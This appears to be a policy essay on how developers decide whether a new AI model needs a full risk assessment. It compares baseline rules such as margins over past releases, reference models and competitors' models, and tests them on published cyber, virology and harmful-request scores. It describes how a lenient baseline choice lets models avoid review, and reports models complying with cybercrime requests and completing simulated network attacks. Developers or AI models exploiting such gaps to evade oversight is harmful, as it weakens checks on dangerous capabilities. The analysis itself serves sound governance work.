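| 40% | 65% | 99.5% |

For a single release, these margins are equally strict at a baseline of 25%. Over five releases, they allow the same total rise from a starting score of about 17%, because the relative margin compounds. The relative margin is still much stricter at low scores, but a model that starts at 1% can pass 50% after 22 releases without triggering review.

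Comparing with the last release can also cause false alarms. Suppose a developer releases a flagship model that scores 30%, then a small model that scores 15%, then a new flagship that scores 31%. The new flagship is 16 points above the last release but only 1 point above the model it replaces.

### Four ways to limit the drift

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that scores 30%. The developer then releases a new model every two months, with scores of 34%, 38%, 42%, 46% and 50%. The margin for a single release is 5 points.

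| Rule | Models that get a full assessment |
|---|---|
| Compare with the last release | none |
| Compare with a fixed reference model (30%) | 38%, 42%, 46%, 50% |
| Compare with the last fully assessed model | 38%, 46% |
| Compare with the last release, and cap the total rise since the last full assessment at 10 points | 42% |
| Compare with the last release, and review at least every six months | 42% |

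If a developer compares every new model with the same earlier model, the margin sets a fixed threshold. With a baseline of 30% and a 5-point margin, the threshold is 35%. Scores can't drift past it unnoticed, but every later model above 35% needs a full assessment, even if it is no better than one the developer has just assessed. A fixed baseline can also go out of date. In medicine, *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it. Similarly, a risk that a developer accepted two years ago may be larger now if attackers have better tools.

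Comparing the new score with that of the **last fully assessed model** fits the purpose of the trigger, because the developer is relying on that model's assessment to cover the new one. No model can then score more than 5 points above one that experts have examined without triggering a review. Scores can still rise from 30% to 90% over several assessments, which is fine if each assessment judges how risky the model is. If assessors only ask whether the model is much riskier than the previous one, small increases can again add up unchecked.

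A cumulative margin, which adds up score changes across successive models, helps when the developer changes its benchmark and can no longer run the old reference model. The developer can add the rise on the old test to the rise on the new one, although a point on one may not mean the same as a point on the other. The rule also has to specify whether falls count. If scores go from 30% to 34%, 31% and then 35%, the net rise is 5 points, but the rises alone add up to 8. A total that ignores falls will grow through noise even if the models never improve.

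A time limit between reviews doesn't restrict how much a score can rise in that period, so its value depends on how often the developer releases models. If the developer releases a model every two weeks and the margin is 5 points, the score could in principle rise by 60 points before a six-month review.

A footnote in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to using the last assessed model as the baseline. If OpenAI has determined that a model doesn't reach the High threshold, versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. The footnote doesn't settle whether a version exempted this way can be the baseline for the next one. If it can, each new version is effectively compared with the last release again.

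### Biocreep

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard one passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison for the next drug, which can be slightly worse again. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes this as a cycle that makes treatments less effective over time. Because members of the US Congress were worried about it, the Government Accountability Office studied how the Food and Drug Administration had used such trials from 2002 to 2009.

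In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) estimated how well the margins in 174 trials protect patients. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 versions with the same margin and number of patients, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution. They counted how many of the treatments that passed were really worse than the standard.

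| Assumed share of new treatments that are worse | Average share among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The trials filter out some inferior treatments, but not many. In the middle scenario, which the paper calls the most interesting, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse than the standard. Under other assumptions about the spread of effects, the chance ranged from 49% to 62%. These figures are the chance of any loss, however small, in a single trial, so they don't show how much patients lose over several generations.

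Among trials that counted successes, the median margin was 10 percentage points and the average success rate on the standard treatment was 82%. In the worst case, four treatments in a row would each lose 10 points, reducing that rate to 42%. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that trials of heart stents and valves often allowed the risk of a bad outcome to rise by a factor of more than 1.5. Three treatments in a row that each raised the risk by a factor of 1.5 would multiply it by 3.4.

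Such extreme chains should be rare. A trial normally has a 2.5% chance of passing a treatment that falls short by the whole margin, so four such treatments in a row would all pass about 4 times in 10 million. But according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the 2.5% can rise to 8–10% if one in ten participants switches to the other group's treatment, because switching makes the treatments look more alike. At 10%, all four would pass once in 10,000 attempts, and treatments with smaller shortfalls would pass much more often.

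An AI trigger that only compares two scores gives less protection than a trial. On a large, precise benchmark, a true rise of 4 points will almost always stay below a 5-point review margin, and so will the next 4-point rise. A small token budget can also make two models look more alike than they are.

The usual remedy in medicine is to keep a link to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the comparison drug's placebo trials, and not only on its results in an earlier trial against another drug. The equivalent for AI would be to keep measuring how much a model helps an attacker compared with having no such model.

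### Are models from before July 2025 a sound baseline?

The EU code mostly compares a new model with a fully assessed one, but it lets models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 serve as references without that assessment.

Some evidence suggests that these older models were safe enough. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it expected that models soon would be. OpenAI was judging its own models, and it set a high bar for severe harm. The report is also weak evidence about harmful manipulation, one of the code's four compulsory risks, because it moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework.

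Medical guidance is stricter about what can serve as a standard. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that comparing a new treatment with an established one works only if there is already rich evidence for the established one. Showing that two experimental therapies are similar adds little if nobody knows whether either works. A model is a similarly weak standard if its only qualification is having been on sale for a while, although the code does exclude models that the provider has reasonable grounds to think are unsafe.

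The exemption covers models with very different abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the code's systemic-risk category. A provider with several eligible models can choose the one with the highest score, since Appendix 2 doesn't require it to use the latest or the weakest.

A provider that chooses the reference model after seeing the scores can take advantage of luck as well as real differences between models. Suppose a provider has five equally capable models, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on a separate sample of 100 tasks. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 5.8 points above the true rate, which is more than a 5-point margin. The provider should therefore choose the reference model before seeing the scores, or rerun the chosen model on new tasks.

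For a small model with modest abilities, a reference model from early 2025 still seems acceptable when testing for cyberattack or biological weapons risks, provided that the developer's own tests of the reference model were sound. It's much less convincing as a reference for manipulation risks.

### Can a "similarly safe" model become the next reference?

Samwald and colleagues don't directly answer whether a similarly safe model can itself be a reference, and the code can be read either way. A provider must put every model, including a similarly safe one, through the full assessment process before release and report on it. If that counts as completing the process, the similarly safe model meets the first condition for being a reference.

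But Appendix 2.2 refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that a model whose provider used the exemptions hasn't completed all of it. The narrower reading seems better because it fits the code's aim of reducing risk and prevents drift. A provider could still make a similarly safe model a reference by completing the parts it skipped, such as evaluation by independent experts.

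On the wider reading, each model could rely on the one before it. If the AI Office accepted a rise of 1 point as negligible, ten successive models could raise the score by 10 points in total without any of them needing outside evaluation. The required safety margin would slow this rise, or stop it if the margin were at least as large as the 1-point allowance.

Such a chain would also delay the consequences when a reference model loses its status. Suppose model B relies on model A, and model C relies on B. If A loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference for B or do the work it skipped. If B stops qualifying as a reference only at the end of that period, C may get another six months, so it could keep its exemptions for a year after A lost its status.

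Some other rules still apply during the six months. The provider can only keep a model on the market if it considers the risks acceptable. The code also gives a serious incident with a similar model as an example of a reason to update the risk report, and its definition of "similar model" includes reference models. If A caused a serious incident, the provider might therefore have to reassess B well before the deadline.

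### Comparing with other companies' models

A developer may argue that its new model should be compared with models its competitors already offer, because the concern is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen without it. If anyone can download a model that solves 33% of hazardous tasks, a new model that solves 34% gives attackers little extra help. The EU code uses similar reasoning when it exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one can be downloaded.

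This is a good argument about a single release when the same attackers can actually use the other model. It's weaker when the competitor keeps the model on its own servers, because a score from tests without safeguards doesn't show how much help an ordinary user can get from it. The competitor can also improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

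The main objection to comparing a new model with a competitor's is that both companies' standards can fall together. Suppose two companies each skip a full assessment if their new model scores no more than 5 points above the other's latest one. Company A is at 30%, B releases a model at 34%, A follows with 38% and B with 42%. Neither has to run a full assessment, although each company's own score rises by 8 points from one release to the next. If they keep alternating, the rule allows each company a rise of up to 10 points per release, twice what it would allow if each compared the new model with its own last one.

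The same can happen with safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let developers collectively weaken their standards over time. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the frameworks would score 51%.

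All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. This makes comparison with competitors more worrying, because without a fixed limit outsiders may not notice that the standard has changed. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions, and some of the frameworks have been revised since.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do about competitors

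Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
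- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition should prevent companies from undercutting each other, but it doesn't stop them all from lowering their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. If a competitor blocks 80% of harmful requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could fall to 81% and still be more protective. Whether that would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk is a matter of judgement, and several adjustments could each seem too small to matter.

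Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that step.

The clause may change, since the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release; reviews at fixed stages don't need a baseline score.

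Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The argument has some force, but any of the leading companies could use it, and each could be waiting for the others.

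The two policies differ when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI keeps its usual safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has fallen short. Anthropic follows the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that competitors comply, and otherwise follows its own less ambitious plan. That plan includes maintaining or improving its present protections against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic intends to do regardless of what others do.

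### Older tools and human performance

Both companies also use fixed baselines, which neither a series of small rises nor a competitor's careless release can raise. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and its Frontier Governance Framework uses the same date. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

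Human performance is another possible comparison. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. A human baseline can also drift if people use AI to do more. OpenAI avoids this by comparing a model's effect on its researchers with what they could do in 2024.

The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In this invented example, novices attempt a hazardous task in a simulation, and 34% succeed with the new model's help.

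| Baseline | Success rate | Change with the new model | 5-point margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the tools of 2021 | 5% | +29 points | fires | fires |
| Novices with the last fully assessed model | 24% | +10 points | fires | fires |
| Novices with the last release | 30% | +4 points | does not fire | does not fire |
| Novices with a competitor's model | 33% | +1 point | does not fire | does not fire |
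| Experts without AI | 60% | −26 points | does not fire | does not fire |

A developer that wanted to avoid review could choose any of the last three rows. The expert baseline is especially lenient, because it doesn't account for how much the model helps people who aren't experts.

Comparing a new model with older tools also has problems. Testers need volunteers who will work without recent AI, which is difficult now that ordinary search engines include AI-written answers. The comparison can exaggerate how much harm a new model adds when attackers already have good alternatives. Once one model scores far above the tools of 2021, nearly all its successors will too, so the comparison no longer distinguishes between them. It is more useful for deciding what safeguards a model needs, as part of a full assessment, than as a quick test for deciding whether to run that assessment.

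## What would each rule have flagged in real score histories?

On eight pairs of published scores, a 5-point margin, a 20% relative margin and an odds ratio of 1.5 would each have triggered review six times. The three rules give the same result on only four of the pairs, and they split differently on each of the other four. It is unclear whether the flagged models were more dangerous. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who had language models didn't finish the core work significantly more often than those who had only the internet.

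At a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 and the 20% relative margin both set the threshold at 60%. The odds ratio is more lenient than the relative margin at lower baselines and stricter at higher ones. It is stricter than the 5-point margin at baselines below about 12% and above about 83%.

### Eight pairs of scores

A fair comparison of two models' scores uses the same tasks and set-up for both, which outsiders often can't confirm. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on biology and chemistry tests against STREAM, a list of 23 reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

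The lowest baseline comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March 2026. In the April revision of the launch paper, the best frontier model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the same minimal software that connects every model to the games. The highest baseline comes from ARC-AGI-1, an older test in the series. ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI reported 98.5% for Astra in September.

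Four pairs concern cyberattacks:

- CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, counts how often a model completes a whole attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, lists Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview (29.2%) and its successor Mythos 5 (36.7%).
- ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3% and 78.5%) and Astra (42.4% and 100%).
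- The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version managed 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the test from 322 questions about practical laboratory work.

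The last pair measures unwanted behaviour. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, gave models 40 blunt requests for help with cybercrime from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 8% of the time and GPT-4 13%. These models come from different companies, so a business might make this comparison before replacing one with the other.

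| Test | Scores | Points | Relative change | Odds ratio | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% to 62.7% | +62.2 | +12,440% | 335 | all |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% to 42.4% | +12.1 | +40% | 1.69 | all |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% to 100% | +21.5 | +27% | infinite | all |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 | +30 | +100% | 3.5 | all |
| CyScenarioBench | 29.2% to 36.7% | +7.5 | +26% | 1.41 | 5 points, 20% |
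| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% to 57.4% | +9.1 | +19% | 1.44 | 5 points |
| HarmBench cybercrime requests | 8% to 13% | +5 | +63% | 1.72 | 20%, odds |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% to 98.5% | +1 | +1% | 1.68 | odds |

The changes and verdicts are calculated from the published scores, and none of these organisations applied the three rules. In both ARC pairs, the first score is from an Anthropic model and the second is from an OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models alone, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% for Opus 4.6 to 30.2% for Opus 5 in July, which also triggers all three rules. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for solving games in few moves, so its score isn't a simple share of successes and its odds ratio has no literal meaning.

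### Where the rules disagree

The most informative disagreement between the rules is over the virology pair. The relative margin required a score above 58.0% and the odds margin required one above 58.4%, so two or three more correct answers would have triggered them. The 9.1-point rise is probably real, since it would be about 2.3 standard errors even if the two models had answered separate samples of 322 questions.

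Anthropic also ran a trial in which people worked on virology tasks with a model's help. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that the 5-point margin worked better than the two rules that didn't flag Mythos Preview, because under those rules a model that cut such failures by about a third would not have been reviewed.

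On CyScenarioBench, whether the odds rule flags the rise depends on the baseline. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. But if the last fully assessed model had been Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6%, the rise to 36.7% would be 20 points, with an odds ratio of 2.9, and every rule would flag it.

The published rates for the HarmBench pair are rounded to whole percentages, so the real difference could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, and the 5-point margin might or might not trigger review. A developer should apply the rule to the raw counts.

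The choice of prompts matters more. On 100 prompts from another public collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 50% of the time and GPT-4 45%, so no rule would flag GPT-4's score. On 100 prompts that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote to sound like ordinary technical questions, Claude complied 93% of the time and GPT-4 99%. The 5-point margin and the odds rule would flag that rise, but the relative margin would not.

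### Which rises could be luck?

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is far too large to be noise. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, so if OpenAI tested both models on all of them, the 12-point rise is more than five standard errors. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, but a rise of 21.5 points to a perfect score is still hard to explain by chance.

On The Last Ones, the success rate doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview, from three of 10 attempts to six of 10. That triggers every rule, but it is a difference of three successes. If the two versions were equally capable, and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded overall, the later version would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time.

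Results on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, strengthen the case that the improvement was real. The early version never completed it, and the later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur about 11% of the time. Over both networks, the later version succeeded nine times and the early one three times, and the corresponding probability falls to about 3%. Either network alone would have given a developer much weaker evidence.

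The smaller changes are harder to separate from noise:

- On ARC-AGI-1, if the test has 100 tasks, the whole rise is one task.
- The HarmBench rates correspond to about three requests out of 40 for one model and five for the other. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report a standard error of 1 point for each rate, but it comes from repeating the same test five times, so it leaves out the luck of which 40 requests are in the set.
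- On CyScenarioBench, each model would need about 210 independent runs before a 7.5-point rise exceeded the margin that equally capable models break 5% of the time.

The odds rule raised an alarm in six of eight cases, but its record looks worse than that count suggests. Two of the alarms, on ARC-AGI-1 and HarmBench, are based on a handful of tasks, and the rule missed the virology rise, which is probably real.

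### The same model in two set-ups

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. All three rules would flag this difference, which has an odds ratio of almost 600, even though the model didn't change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the start of the AGI era (AI that can do whatever humans can) based on the higher score.

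Changing the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, can also trigger a flag. On the standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Of the three rules, only the 5-point margin would flag this increase. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low effort.

On the second harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The model probably isn't better at the lower effort setting, but odds are so sensitive near 100% that the odds ratio between the two scores is about 14, larger than for most of the changes between different models.

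AISI points out that large jumps can happen without a new release, since later iterations of the same model can be notably stronger. A trigger that applied only to newly named models would have missed the change from 3 to 6 completions. The difference between versions also confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some people argued that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because several tests had used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

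Many of the first comparisons added to the confusion because they used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber challenges, GPT-5.5 solved five every time and Mythos Preview solved all six. Newer tests that left more room for higher scores, such as ExploitGym, showed a much larger gap. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A developer still using the older tests could have concluded from any of the three rules that little had changed.

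### Partial credit and full completion

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack. The two measures lead to different verdicts on the same runs.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 of 32 (50%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | all three rules fire |
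| Full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | the 5-point margin fires, but relative change and the odds ratio have no finite value |

If the three successful runs had each failed at the last step, the average would have fallen by less than one point, to 68%, and all three rules would still have fired. But full completions would have stayed at zero, so none of the rules would have fired on that measure. Full completions didn't show earlier progress either. Opus 4.6 could do half the attack, yet it had the same completion rate as a model that couldn't do the first step.

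Partial credit therefore gives earlier warning. But steps differ in difficulty and importance, and an attacker may gain nothing from an attack that stops halfway. ExploitBench, for example, awards points for each of 16 capabilities on the way to running arbitrary code on the target. A model that reached the eighth capability on every flaw would score 50% without completing an attack.

Averages can also leave out a first success. Epoch AI's combined index uses the share of steps completed, but AISI reported only full completions for the later Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI therefore couldn't include the first time any model completed that network.

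OpenAI counts each of its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, which exaggerates the effect, a rise in the success rate per attempt from 4% to 8% would raise the score on this measure from 48% to 74%. The 5-point margin would flag only the rise on the 16-attempt measure.

### What do experts think a higher score is worth?

A flagged rise matters for safety only if it means more expected harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to measure that link by asking cybersecurity experts about a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company. The experts estimated the probability of one step in the attack, that the group manages to develop and deploy its malware. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% without AI.

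The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve. They then compared and revised their answers.

They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The rules give different results at the two ends of the first range. A rise from 25% to 30% is exactly 5 points and a relative increase of exactly 20%, so it triggers none of the three rules, while a rise from 25% to 35% triggers all of them.

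The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what it meant for a model to solve harder tasks. The average final estimate rose from 39% to 58% in one group, and from 30% to 33% in the other, when the hardest task the model could solve went from taking the best humans two hours to taking them four. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than a competition task, and that using a model well is a rare skill.

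On these estimates, the same improvement on a benchmark could add either 19 points of risk or 3, and choosing a margin can't settle which figure is right. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only five experts, three in one group and two in the other. Two more finished the exercise, but the researchers dropped them for misreading the question. The experts had 15 minutes per task, and some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed their estimates up.

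*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack. It estimated four factors for each: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success and the damage done. In seven of the nine, the AI models of the time increased the total risk. Nine experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and language models acting as experts gave estimates for all nine. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

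Their approach shows that a margin on any single score can miss a large rise in expected harm, which is roughly the product of the four factors. If each factor rose by exactly 20%, none would exceed a 20% margin, but expected harm would slightly more than double (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). The experts disagreed most about quantities that a benchmark doesn't measure, such as the number of attackers and attempts.

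### Do higher cyber scores lead to more attacks?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that capability tests alone can't establish risk, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage they would do. Their 100 technical prompts covered small, realistic tasks, such as searching a computer's files for passwords. The three models they tested complied about 90% of the time or more and answered about half the prompts correctly. They still judged the risk moderate, because the help saved attackers some time but didn't let them attack on a much larger scale, and complete beginners still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish.

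The paper's main historical example is phishing. Language models have been able to write convincing scam emails since at least ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023. Scammers were probably never limited by their ability to write emails. The paper also considers the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. It accepts that risk frameworks miss things, but argues that researchers still have to set priorities.

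This argument is sound, but its evidence comes from models that answered questions in a chat window. Models in 2026 can carry out long attacks on their own, at least in simulations. AISI cautions that its networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results show only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems once it has access to them.

Some real-world evidence points to a larger effect, though so far mostly among defenders. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their own code. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Much of the increase may be due to money rather than capability, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. In curl, a heavily checked free program, Mythos Preview found one minor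 flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

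Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rate was slightly lower with the models, so none of the three rules would have flagged it. The researchers had picked these models for their strong biology benchmark scores, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

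Counting partial credit again gives a different result. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of this group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. All three rules would flag that difference, although it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its results are consistent with a completion rate anywhere from a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times as high. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones score higher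 on virology tests.

Before the results were known, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that language models would more than double the share of people who finished the core tasks, from 12% without them to 27% with them. Both predictions were too high. Estimates of harm based on benchmark scores rely on the same kind of judgement, usually with no experiment to correct them.
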